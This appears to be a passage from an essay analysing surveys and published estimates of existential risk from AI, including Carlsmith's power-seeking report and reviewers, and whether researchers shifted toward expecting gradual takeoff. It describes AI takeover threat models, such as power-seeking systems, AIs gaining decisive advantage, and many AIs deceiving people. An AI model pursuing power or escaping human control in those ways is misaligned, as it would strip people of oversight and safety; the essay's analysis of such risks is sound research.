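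Bensinger noticed that respondents who gave high probabilities left more of these comments, though he didn't know why. The comments therefore reflect the pessimists' thinking better than the median respondent's.

The researchers surveyed by Clarke and colleagues also estimated the overall chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and Clarke reported their answers in a comment on Bensinger's results. The median estimate was 10% and the mean 23% with no deadline, and 5% and 12% for the next 50 years. Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that effective altruists, rationalists and others concerned with the long-term future did no further work on AI safety or governance. The median then rose to 25% and the mean to 32%. Respondents apparently thought their own community would prevent a good part of the danger. They might be right, but people who expected the field to achieve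 nothing would be unlikely to stay in it.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Bensinger's. Clarke's question covered war and misuse as well as misalignment, so a consistent person's answer should be at least as high as their answer to Bensinger's misalignment question, but the median was a third as high. The two surveys had different respondents and worded their questions differently, and either difference could explain the gap.

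### Estimates that people gave in public

Before 2020, the most quoted estimates came from the 2008 Oxford poll. In *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird wrote that the poll's figures had probably influenced his own choice of career, which worried him because the poll was so informal. He expected people to treat the estimates in Toby Ord's new book the same way for another dozen years. So he compiled a spreadsheet of every estimate he could find, hoping that the effects of many different numbers on readers would roughly cancel out. He put a blank copy at the top of the post so that readers could write down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's.

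The estimates for AI in Aird's May 2020 spreadsheet range from 0.05% over the next hundred years, in James Fodor's critique of Ord's book, to 50%, from Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI. Most of the others are between 5% and 10%. Paul Christiano's figure of about 10% is for the expected loss of value, not the chance of a catastrophe. He called it "kind of a random number" and said he would give different ones if asked again.

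Rohin Shah's estimates are the only ones there that depend on takeoff. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in which AI systems work against people at about 5%, rising to about 70% if takeoff was discontinuous, though he was much less certain of the second figure. If both figures are right, he thought a discontinuous takeoff was at most about 7% likely, because 70% of 7% is about 5%. Aird warned that Shah may not have meant the numbers very literally, and thought Shah had since raised the 5% to about 9% because he had become more pessimistic about discontinuous scenarios.

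A later copy of the database, *xrisk questions*, has more estimates. Ben Garfinkel gave 0.1% to 1% for an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on AI risk, gave 33% to 50% for this century, though he may have meant existential risk in general. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, gave somewhere between 33% and 50% in 2014 and 5% to 30% in 2020, so either he had become more optimistic or his opinion wasn't stable.

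This copy also contains errors, which somebody introduced when converting each estimate into a single machine-readable probability. Garfinkel's range became 5.5%, which is ten times its midpoint. Christiano's 10% became 1%, and Tallinn's range became a probability of 41.5, or 4,150%.

In the notes to the live version, Aird writes that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, since many of these people had talked to each other or seen each other's numbers. Ten similar estimates may tell us little more than two or three would. The people surveyed also estimated different things over different periods. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed how people produce such numbers. They found no single best method, but complained that researchers often quote figures from poor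 applications of a method when more rigorous ones exist. They wanted more use of structured techniques such as Delphi, in which experts give estimates, see the rest of the group's answers and then revise their own.

When Aird added Bensinger's results to the database, they were about the fourth highest of roughly 15. This surprised Aird, since many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. Bensinger suspected that optimists were more willing to publish, because calling a risk small but worth worrying about sounds sober and scientific, while calling it large sounds like prophesying doom. Aird replied that anonymous surveys should then generally give high estimates, but three earlier ones had not. Of those three, only Clarke's survey is much evidence against Bensinger's explanation, because the other two covered quite different groups, the guests at a 2008 conference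 and machine-learning researchers in 2016.

### Ord's one in ten

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years. His total for all causes is about one in six, so AI makes up more than half of it. He gives engineered pandemics about one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change about one in a thousand each.

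In an interview that Aird quotes, Ord explained how he reached the 10%. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, an 80% chance that humanity would get through the transition still in charge of the future. That left a 20% chance of failure, and half of that is 10%. He challenged anyone who put the chance of success much above 80% to explain why, given that the people trying to align AI found it extremely difficult and were not that hopeful.

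The argument has some force, but it relies on the opinions of people who probably chose to work on alignment because they expected it to be hard. Fodor gave his 0.05% estimate in direct reply to Ord, whose estimate was 200 times higher. Fodor's figure covered only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. He gave it mainly to show how much he disagreed, and he asked readers not to take it very seriously.

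Ord also said that his figures were accurate only to an order of magnitude. They allow for the efforts he expected people to make once they took the risks seriously. *xrisk questions* gives his estimate for a world that mostly keeps ignoring the risks, which is about one in three for all causes together. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and he expected people to remove one of them in time. A reader who agrees with Ord about the dangers but thinks he is too hopeful about the response could end up with a number twice as high as his.

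### Drawing the risk year by year

The research organisation Ought had built Elicit, a tool that let people draw a probability distribution by typing in how likely an event was in each period. Several discussions on LessWrong used it in 2020, but only some of them concerned risk. *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread* describes one in which 14 users forecast when AGI would arrive, but not whether it would be dangerous.

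*Forecasting thread: existential risk* (2020) asked when an existential catastrophe of any kind would happen, if ever. It had received eight forecasts by 26 September. Their average put the chance of a catastrophe before 2120 at 19.3%, with the greatest risk in 2040.

This is close to Ord's one in six, but it hardly counts as independent support. One participant started from Ord's figure, lowered it slightly and moved more of the risk to the years when people expected AGI. Two others multiplied their own forecasts for AGI by about 50%, their estimate of the chance that it would turn out badly. One of them said that with more thought the 50% could rise to 90% or fall to 10%.

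The other participant had chosen 50% because well-informed people disagreed so widely. When Aird asked which people, the participant named MIRI and the researcher Wei Dai on the pessimistic side, and Christiano and others on the optimistic side. Aird pointed out that the few estimates from people at or near MIRI were around 40% to 50% and that Christiano's was around 10%, so an average should be nearer 30%. The participant agreed that 40% might have been better. That change would lower this person's total by several percentage points, since nearly all of it came from AI.

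Another exchange was about whose estimates deserve attention. A commenter mostly listened to people who had shown that they could reason seriously about strange futures, and couldn't think of any who put the risk below 10%. Aird named several, including Garfinkel and the philosopher Will MacAskill. Aird also objected that someone who thinks the long-term future is safe, or that nobody can influence it, has no reason to spend years showing that they can reason about it. He had never shown that he could reason about tax policy, because he thought other things mattered more, and someone who thought tax policy was all-important could dismiss his opinion on the same grounds. He still thought specialists deserved more weight, but expected their estimates to be too high on average.

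In November 2020, LessWrong readers could also answer a set of Elicit questions. One was whether AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, with no deadline. Another was whether it would do so if everyone in the alignment research community stopped working on safety that day. At one point the three highest answers to the first question were 85%, 80% and 76%, and the reader who had answered 85% asked why everyone else was so optimistic.

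Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting AI, put the chance of catastrophe at 53% with the community's work and 93% without it. A commenter calculated that this implied a 43% chance that the community would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen (40 points out of 93), and only a 7% chance that things would go well without it. That 7% had to include both the chance that the engineers who build AI systems would solve the problem themselves and the chance that the whole worry was mistaken. Kokotajlo replied that he had answered quickly and could easily have made a mistake. On reflection, he kept the 7% and wondered whether his 53% estimate was too optimistic.

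The same page asked how likely a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense was, and how likely a catastrophe was with and without one. Together with the overall probability of catastrophe, this makes four numbers, any three of which determine the other:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | slow) × P(slow) + P(catastrophe | fast) × P(fast)

One reader checked whether their four answers were consistent. The reader's intuitive estimate of the probability of a catastrophe given a fast takeoff was 41%, but the other three answers implied 47.6%. The reader entered the calculated number, and someone else objected that this always corrects the answer to the last question. It would be better to adjust all four answers until they are consistent. A gap of about 7 points from someone careful enough to check gives some idea of how precise the other responses are likely to be.

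### Carlsmith and his reviewers

In April 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* he called it a statement of his personal "rough, unstable" views. He broke the argument into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

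- By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform people at powerful tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand how having power would help them (65%).
- There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It will be much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
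- Some of these systems will seek power in ways that do a great deal of damage (65%).
- This will grow until people have lost power altogether (40%).
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%, according to a May 2022 note on *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the draft and give their own probabilities. The questionnaire, which Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) filled in as *Alignment report reviewer questions*, explains the probabilities in terms of bets. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather bet $10,000 on one face of a ten-sided die than on the event. Twelve reviews are public. Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's in 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in 2023, and most of the rest date from 2021.

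| Reviewer | Possible by 2070 | Alignment hard | Great damage | People lose power | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 95% | – | – | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, for reference* | 65% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% |
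| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | under 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

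(Soares gave a single figure of 95% for everything after the third step.)

The median estimate was a little under 3% and the mean was about 17%, nearly all of it from Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland. Reviewers with similar estimates sometimes had quite different reasons. Wallace reached 2% because he doubted the technology would exist by 2070. The anonymous engineer thought it almost certainly would, but expected people to catch the problems before they did much damage. The reviewers weren't a sample of AI safety researchers. Several were academic philosophers, and Aschenbrenner described himself as less steeped in the debate than others.

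Aschenbrenner thought that people would usually be able to stop a misaligned system, because it would appear in a world full of other capable AIs. He compared it to China, a powerful and in his view badly misaligned agent that other countries keep in check. He thought things would go wrong only if one system leapt ahead very suddenly or many systems deceived people together for years. Carlsmith replied that his own argument required neither. No single human has taken over the world, and humans constantly keep each other in check, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. Many competing AIs could leave people in the same position. Aschenbrenner needs a further reason to think that people would stay competitive in such a world, and, as Carlsmith said, his suggestions (defensive AI and control over computer chips) might well work only for a while.

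The two most pessimistic reviewers objected to multiplying the probabilities of many steps. Doing so tends to give a small number, because people are reluctant to put any step near 100% and may forget that things are already going badly if the first four steps have come true. Kokotajlo's own steps multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low. He thought that survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland similarly wrote that listing the steps to catastrophe may push everyone towards low estimates. He would rather ask how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely.

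They are right that the layout can affect the answer. But listing everything that must go right creates the opposite problem, because multiplying those steps makes survival look unlikely. Someone who tried both and got 5% one way and 60% the other would know not to put much trust in either estimate.

### Which numbers are about the same thing

The probability of a catastrophe from any cause must be at least as high as the probability of one from AI, which must be at least as high as the probability of one from misaligned AI alone. Extending the deadline can't lower the probability. The same person could therefore believe Carlsmith's 5% by 2070, Ord's 10% by 2120 and the 30% with no deadline from Bensinger's median respondent, but couldn't consistently believe both that 30% and the 10% from Clarke's survey.

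| Event | Deadline | Estimates | What they can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Carlsmith 5%; reviewers' median just under 3% | Each other, since everyone answered the same questions |
| Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | About 2120 | Ord 10%; Fodor 0.05% | Each other, roughly, as Fodor covered only one route; Carlsmith's, allowing for the extra 50 years |
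| Future drastically worse because AI doesn't do what its deployers wanted | None | Bensinger's respondents: median 30%, mean 40% | Ord's and Carlsmith's, as an upper limit for someone with the same views |
| Future drastically worse for lack of technical safety research | None | Bensinger's respondents: median 20%, mean 30% | None of the others |
| Existential catastrophe due to AI, including war and misuse | None | Clarke's respondents: median 10%, mean 23% | Bensinger's misalignment question, which should come out no higher |
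| The same | 50 years | Clarke's respondents: median 5%, mean 12% | Carlsmith's, roughly, though his covers fewer kinds of catastrophe |
| Existential catastrophe from any cause | About 2120 | Average of eight Elicit forecasts 19.3%; Ord about 17% | Each other, but at least one forecast started from Ord's |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AGI | None | LessWrong readers in November 2020: single answers up to 85% | No group estimate, because readers chose whether to answer and could see each other's numbers |
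| Share of the future's expected value lost through misalignment | None | Christiano about 10% | None of the others, because it isn't the probability of an event |
| Arrival of AGI | None | Distributions from 14 LessWrong users | None of the others, because it isn't a risk |

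## Do the answers show that gradual-takeoff views had spread?

Respondents to the 2020 scenario survey rated the "Superintelligence" scenario no more likely than war or misuse, and 69% had lowered their estimate for it since joining the field. Clarke and colleagues, who ran the survey, did not conclude from this that researchers had stopped expecting a fast takeoff. They told a critic on LessWrong to treat the results cautiously, as "signposts" to the scenarios people found most plausible.

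A direct question about takeoff would have been better evidence. Bensinger didn't ask one, and Clarke's published results don't include one. The nearest questions, in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and on LessWrong in November 2020, weren't aimed specifically at safety researchers. Another reader of the scenario survey described a project to have people rate takeoff speed separately from other features of a scenario, such as the kind of AI involved, but was still struggling with the questions. Other small polls, such as a show of hands at a workshop, may have gone unrecorded.

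### From catastrophes to takeoffs

Respondents to Clarke's survey had to assume that a catastrophe had happened, so their answers reflect both how likely they thought a fast takeoff was and how dangerous they thought it would be.

Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 30% chance of a fast takeoff and a 70% chance of a gradual one. They put the chance of catastrophe at 40% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it is gradual.

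- Fast takeoff and catastrophe: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
- Gradual takeoff and catastrophe: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

This person's overall chance of catastrophe is 19%, and fast takeoff accounts for 0.12 / 0.19, or 63%, of it. If asked which kind of takeoff led to a catastrophe, they would say it was probably a fast one, even though they think a gradual takeoff is more than twice as likely overall.

The 30% is a realistic figure for someone who believes in gradual takeoff. In an online discussion of his disagreement with Yudkowsky, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own economic definition, at about 30%, and the chance of the crazier kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines at 10% to 20%. If Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, also thought fast takeoffs were four times as dangerous as gradual ones, he would have to expect them to cause most catastrophes.

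The general rule is easiest to see with odds:

odds of fast takeoff given a catastrophe = odds of fast takeoff × P(catastrophe | fast) / P(catastrophe | gradual)

In the example, the odds of a fast takeoff are 3 to 7 and fast takeoffs are four times as dangerous, so the odds that a catastrophe came from a fast takeoff are 12 to 7. The rule also works in reverse. Someone who attributes 40% of catastrophes to fast takeoffs (odds of 2 to 3) and thinks fast takeoffs are four times as dangerous must put the odds of a fast takeoff at 2 to 12, a probability of about 14%. As long as fast takeoff is the more dangerous kind, its probability can't be higher than its share of catastrophes.

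In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah gave almost all the numbers needed to work out how much of the risk came from a sudden jump. He guessed, very roughly, that there was a 10% chance of AI systems causing human extinction by working against people if those already worried about the long-term future did nothing more to prevent it. He put the risk given a sudden jump at 70%, the same shaky figure as in Aird's database, but didn't say how likely such a jump was. If he thought it was 5% likely, jumps would contribute 3.5 of his 10 percentage points, and if he thought it was 10% likely, they would contribute 7. So although Shah's biggest reason for optimism was that takeoff would be gradual, he could consistently have said that most AI catastrophes follow a sudden jump.

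Not everyone agrees that fast takeoffs are more dangerous. In the 2021 chat log, Yudkowsky imagines an opponent describing a period of AI-driven growth before the most powerful systems arrive, and he replies that everyone still dies. For someone that certain of disaster, a fast takeoff is about as dangerous as a slow one, so the share of catastrophes that follow a fast takeoff roughly equals the probability of a fast takeoff.

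Someone could also think that gradual takeoffs are worse. Clarke's survey counted wars and misuse, and both have more chances to occur during a long period in which many governments and companies have powerful AI. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% after a fast takeoff and 20% after a gradual one. If they think the two takeoffs are equally likely, they will attribute only a third of catastrophes to fast takeoff, which is less than the 50% chance they give it, so the upper limit does not hold.

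### Fast takeoffs that count as something else

If all the respondents thought that fast takeoff was more dangerous, their shares for it would be a useful upper limit, but nobody asked them for those shares. The "Superintelligence" scenario of Clarke and colleagues requires a single system with hostile goals as well as a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff that leads to catastrophe in any other way belongs under another scenario on the list.

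For example, a company might suddenly get far ahead with a system that does exactly what it is told, and its directors might use the system to seize power, which would count as misuse. If a rival government launched missiles to stop the company first, the catastrophe would count as war. If the jump produced several systems that seek influence, it would fit the second part of "What failure looks like", since the survey's description of that scenario doesn't mention how fast the systems become capable. Even the catastrophe could be slow. Jaan Tallinn gave some probability to "slow motion doom" because he expected an AI to maximise its chance of winning, as the Go program AlphaGo did, rather than its speed.

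The figure for "Superintelligence" should be lower than the share of catastrophes that follow a fast takeoff. If fast takeoffs are more dangerous, the probability of a fast takeoff is also lower than that share, so we can't tell from this whether that probability is higher or lower than the "Superintelligence" figure.

The table shows how likely a respondent who gave "Superintelligence" 16%, the mean, would think a fast takeoff is. This depends on how many other catastrophes they would also attribute to a fast takeoff and how dangerous they think a fast takeoff is compared with a gradual one.

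| Catastrophes that follow a fast takeoff | Fast is half as dangerous | Equally dangerous | Twice as dangerous | Four times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% ("Superintelligence" only) | 28% | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| 40% | 57% | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | 43% | 27% |

A respondent could give the same survey answer whether they thought fast takeoff was very unlikely or three times as likely as gradual takeoff.

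A year after the survey, Sam Clarke helped separate the features that its options had combined. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven stories in which AI systems with undesirable goals end up making the most important decisions about the future. For each story, they asked whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, far faster than past progress would suggest, whether one system takes over or many, and what goals the systems have. Three of the stories are by Christiano, two are by the researcher Andrew Critch, one is by Daniel Kokotajlo, and one is the classic "brain in a box" story. The last column of the table is a guess at where a respondent would have put each story. Clarke and Martin matched only three of the stories to the survey.

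| Story | Sudden jump? | Who takes over | What the systems pursue | Likely survey option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One system | A badly chosen goal, or one that arose by accident in training | "Superintelligence" |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Yes | Several | Production | Part 1 of "What failure looks like", or "other" |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 (Christiano) | No | Many | Goals that are easy to measure | Part 1 |
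| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | No | Many | A world that looks good to people | Part 1, or "other" |
| Production Web (Critch) | No | Many | Production | Part 1, or "other" |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 (Christiano) | No | Many | Accidental goals that make influence useful | Part 2 |
| Soft takeoff to decisive advantage (Kokotajlo) | No | One system | Either kind of bad goal | "Superintelligence", or "other" |

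Critch's flash economy and Kokotajlo's soft takeoff are the important cases for this question. The flash economy is a fast takeoff in which several AI systems become superintelligent within months, but the technology spreads too quickly for any one of them to dominate. Each runs a large part of an industry, and they divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid fighting. People get free housing and luxury goods for the first year. By the second year they depend on the machines and can't stop them, and eventually the machines use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

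In Kokotajlo's story, AI systems spread through the economy with no sudden jump. One of them then buys more hardware, puts more effort into improving itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat everybody else. The ending is much like Bostrom's, but it happens in a world that AI has already changed. Respondents who had this story in mind could reasonably have chosen "Superintelligence". If some did, part of that 16% is about gradual takeoff, and even the top row of the earlier table is too high.

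In a second post, Martin and Clarke examined the assumptions about people behind each story. Their *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?* (2021) presents the two posts together. A sudden takeover requires a system that can seize power from almost nothing, but little explanation of how people respond, because they have no time to act. In the gradual stories, people hand over power themselves, so there has to be a reason why they keep using dangerous systems for years. The usual reason given is competition between companies or countries.

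The danger of a gradual takeoff also depends on how well people can patch misbehaving systems. If patches always work, the takeoff goes well, and if they never work, a series of early accidents may frighten people into stopping. Clarke and Martin thought the most dangerous case was in between, where people come to trust patches that work on weaker systems but later fail on stronger ones. Two researchers who agree about the speed of takeoff could therefore disagree about how dangerous a gradual one is, and give very different answers to the survey.

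Clarke and Martin also made up new stories by varying these assumptions. In one, AI systems that faithfully serve their governments run the armies, misjudge one another and fight a destructive war that nobody can stop. The takeoff in this story is gradual and ends in war, but the story doesn't fit the survey's war scenario, in which people's deliberate actions are the immediate cause.

### What researchers said about takeoff

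The clearest statements about takeoff come from interviews and arguments. In 2019 Asya Bergal, Robert Long and others at AI Impacts interviewed Christiano, Shah, Robin Hanson, Adam Gleave and Ernest Davis. Bergal (2020) wrote in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that all five seemed to expect a takeoff without a discontinuity.

The evidence for this is uneven. Bergal quotes Shah, Gleave and Hanson, cites Christiano's 2018 essay for his view, and gives nothing for Davis. Gleave saw little reason to expect sudden jumps, partly because companies would have to solve some of the safety problems to make useful products. Hanson thought a very fast and concentrated takeoff was possible but less likely than people believed. Shah stressed that he meant gradual, not necessarily slow. He expected AI to become twice as capable as a human, then three times, then four times. He would worry if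 people had AI twice as capable as a human for a few months and then somebody suddenly deployed one 10,000 times as capable.

The five-out-of-five result is weak evidence that gradual-takeoff views had spread, because AI Impacts sought out people who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be safe. Bergal concluded that this optimism often comes from expecting gradual development, which lets people fix problems as they find them. A group of optimists would therefore consist mostly of gradualists, whatever other researchers believed. Bergal's impression was that MIRI's researchers, by contrast, generally expected a fast and possibly discontinuous takeoff, and expected people to patch over problems and redeploy the same systems rather than fix them.

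Some people expect the world to change shockingly fast but without a discontinuity, and they would count as gradualists in Bergal's interviews. The post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such growth "continuous, but fast". Its example is the world economy over the past 10,000 years, which follows a single accelerating trend even though the industrial revolution seems sudden.

In the 2021 chat log, Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would estimate the length of takeoff by finding the point at which AI systems contribute about as much as people, and asking how long the systems then take to become twice as useful. He expected something like a year, not weeks. Once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, an infinite series of them would take 6 + 3 + 1.5 +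 …, or 12 months. Real progress would run into limits long before then, but a person who expects this could honestly say that AI will "quickly" become able to dominate the world. Christiano also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then suddenly started.

Much of their disagreement was about money. Christiano expected companies to be spending trillions of dollars on AI before the most powerful systems arrived, which would make it hard for anyone to pull far ahead. He thought DeepMind had pulled far ahead in Go because individual programmers had written the previous best programs. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if total spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky doubted that regulators would let AI earn enough to attract such sums. He expected the decisive system to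 be a research prototype far more advanced than anything on sale.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for something to bet on. Christiano wanted predictions for the next few years, but Yudkowsky was confident mainly about what would happen near the end, and each found it hard to say what the other's view ruled out. If the two people who had argued about this most couldn't easily work out where they disagreed, a survey with five short descriptions was unlikely to show where 75 people did.

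Christiano's 30% is also less precise than it looks. He defined a fast takeoff as a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it, a threshold he chose to be faster than anything in history. Another commenter pointed out that AI Impacts had found two precedents in estimates of ancient output, around the time of the agricultural revolution, when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong, though he was sceptical of the numbers. A fast takeoff by his definition may therefore be less extraordinary than he intended, and quite different from the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

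### Was gradualism common, or only visible?

The best evidence that gradual views had become common comes from two people who had argued opposite sides since 2008. Hanson told AI Impacts that more people seemed to have distanced themselves from the very fast scenario over time, although he hadn't heard as many new reasons for working on AI risk early. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that effective altruists found essays like Christiano's comforting and nodded along. He said that another such essay would appear three months later, and that he had failed to teach people to stop believing them.

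Yudkowsky's complaint that he was losing is better evidence than Hanson's view that he was winning, because only Hanson had some motive for thinking so, though Yudkowsky was tired and discouraged when he wrote it. Shah's wording also suggests that gradual-takeoff views had spread. He said in 2019 that MIRI "still apparently believes in fast takeoff", as you might say of people who hadn't changed their minds when everyone else had.

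The survey also gives this reading some support. Of the three scenarios in which AI systems take control, only "Superintelligence" was described as a fast takeoff, and it got about a third of their combined probability. If most respondents pictured Christiano's two stories as he told them, with AI spreading gradually through society, they gave gradual takeovers about twice as much probability as sudden ones. This is a fairly natural way to read the answers, but the three scenarios account for only half of the total probability. If respondents thought sudden takeoffs were more likely to end badly, the gap between their probabilities for gradual and sudden takeoffs would be even wider.

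On the other hand, most of the visible support for gradual takeoff came from very few people. Three authors wrote all five of the gradual stories that Clarke and Martin compared, and Christiano wrote three of them. He was also one of the five interviewees and Yudkowsky's opponent in the argument. Shah called himself optimistic compared with other alignment researchers. His optimism rested mainly on gradual takeoff, so this slightly suggests that other researchers were less convinced of it. But they may have agreed with him about speed and doubted that anyone would fix the problems in time.

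People inside the field didn't know what their colleagues thought either. Gleave told AI Impacts that he wished he knew more about what others in the safety community believed, and that it bothered him not to know why they had reached different conclusions. Bergal found that nearly everybody wanted more discussion between people who disagreed, especially with MIRI, whose views many of the optimists said they didn't understand well. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a later series of 17 interviews with safety experts, started from the same complaint that many opinions existed only in people's heads and in lunch conversations.

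By 2020, a sudden takeover by one system was clearly no longer the only scenario that researchers took seriously. It is plausible that many of them, perhaps most, expected a gradual takeoff, but nobody had counted how many did.

### Measuring a change with one survey

Showing that a view has spread requires knowing how common it was before, and the earlier surveys don't establish that because they asked different people different questions. Astral Codex Ten mentions a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of 550 people with varying claims to AI expertise, conducted between 2012 and 2014. Those who worked on the philosophy of AI or in other speculative fields gave about a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, while those in ordinary technical research gave about 7%. Because the two groups differed so much, comparing one in 2013 with the other in 2020 could easily show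 an apparent trend even if nobody had changed their mind.

The only direct evidence of change in Clarke's survey is the 69% who had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence". Clarke and colleagues warned that they may have done so because they took other scenarios more seriously, and this effect can be large. Suppose a researcher sees a 6% chance of a catastrophe from a single hostile system and a 4% chance of one from all other AI scenarios, so "Superintelligence" gets 60% of the total. A few years later, after reading about AI and nuclear war, the researcher raises the 4% to 14%, and "Superintelligence" gets 6 out of 20, or 30%. The estimate has halved, although the researcher is as worried about a fast takeoff as before.

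Respondents also had to remember what they had believed in their first year in the field. That year might have been 2006 for one person and 2018 for another, so the 69% doesn't describe a change over any particular period. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, which would make the true figure higher, though it may be lower if respondents exaggerated how naive they had been.

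New researchers can also shift the balance of views in a field without anyone changing their mind. If ten researchers who all expect a fast takeoff are joined over several years by twenty who have always expected a gradual one, gradualists go from none of the field to two thirds of it. Christiano's essays could have caused such a shift by influencing people who were choosing a career after 2018, and a survey that asked only how each person's views had changed would miss it.

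## How well did the respondents represent the field?

Clarke and colleagues received responses from 75 people and Bensinger from 44. Those answers show what AI safety researchers in general thought only if the people invited were representative of the field and those who replied had similar views to those who didn't. Checking this requires knowing who counts as an AI safety researcher, which nobody had settled in 2020.

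### Who counts?

*What Is AI Safety?*, a philosophy paper from 2025, notes that people still didn't agree on which research belongs to the field, even though it had gained funding and influence with policymakers.

In July 2020, a month before the scenario survey, Gavin Leech gathered several head counts in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, and Leech knew of 37 who did such work full-time. A review of research published in 2019 covered about 110 people. AI Watch, a database of the field, listed 778, but many of them were inactive or worked on existential risks in general.

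Two years later, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese went organisation by organisation and counted 277 full-time technical researchers and 86 people working on governance and other non-technical questions. He thought the total could be anywhere from 140 to 761. He also cites a Vox article that put the number of technical researchers at about 50 in 2020. But he estimated that their number had been growing by 28% a year, which would mean there were about 170 in 2020, over three times the Vox figure.

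McAleese's update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that there were more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, up from fewer than 50 in his first version. One reason for the increase is that he now assumed every organisation had the same number of staff from the year it was founded as it had in 2025, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. A reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI that year.

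The 135 people whom Clarke and colleagues invited could have been most of the field or a small part of it. The survey was for prominent researchers, so the invitees weren't a cross-section of the field, and most beginners were excluded. Leech mentions an AI safety discussion group with 400 members, nearly all of them junior.

Leech's main argument was that these counts also leave out academics whose work helps with AI safety even if they never call it that. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and multiplied this by the share of their work that would help people control AGI:

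relevant share = C × CS × SL + S × SL

Here C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and CS is the share of that research that also makes current systems safer. S is the share of AI research that is about the safety of current systems, and SL is the share of that safety work that will still help with AGI. Leech admits that none of these numbers is obvious. But even with small values, such as 2% for S and 10% for SL, the second term alone is equivalent to about 170 to 210 researchers, more than Clarke and colleagues invited.

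One commenter replied that alignment probably needs people's full attention, and that research by people with other aims won't help much with the core problems. He thought organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, did about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

The narrower definition seems right for a survey about catastrophes, since someone who makes image classifiers robust to noise may never have considered whether machines could take over the world. But under that definition, most people in the field already think the danger is worth their time.

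### Who was on the lists?

The two lists overlapped at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy. Bensinger thought his list had more AI researchers, and Clarke's had more people from small groups and from groups whose main concern wasn't AGI. Some people probably answered both surveys, which would mean the 119 responses came from fewer than 119 people.

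Bensinger included OpenAI and DeepMind, but Clarke's list left them out. This was a serious omission, because the two companies employed about 60 of the 363 researchers in McAleese's 2022 count, or one in six. Neither survey got a response from anyone at DeepMind, unless some of the 17 people who named no employer in Bensinger's survey worked there.

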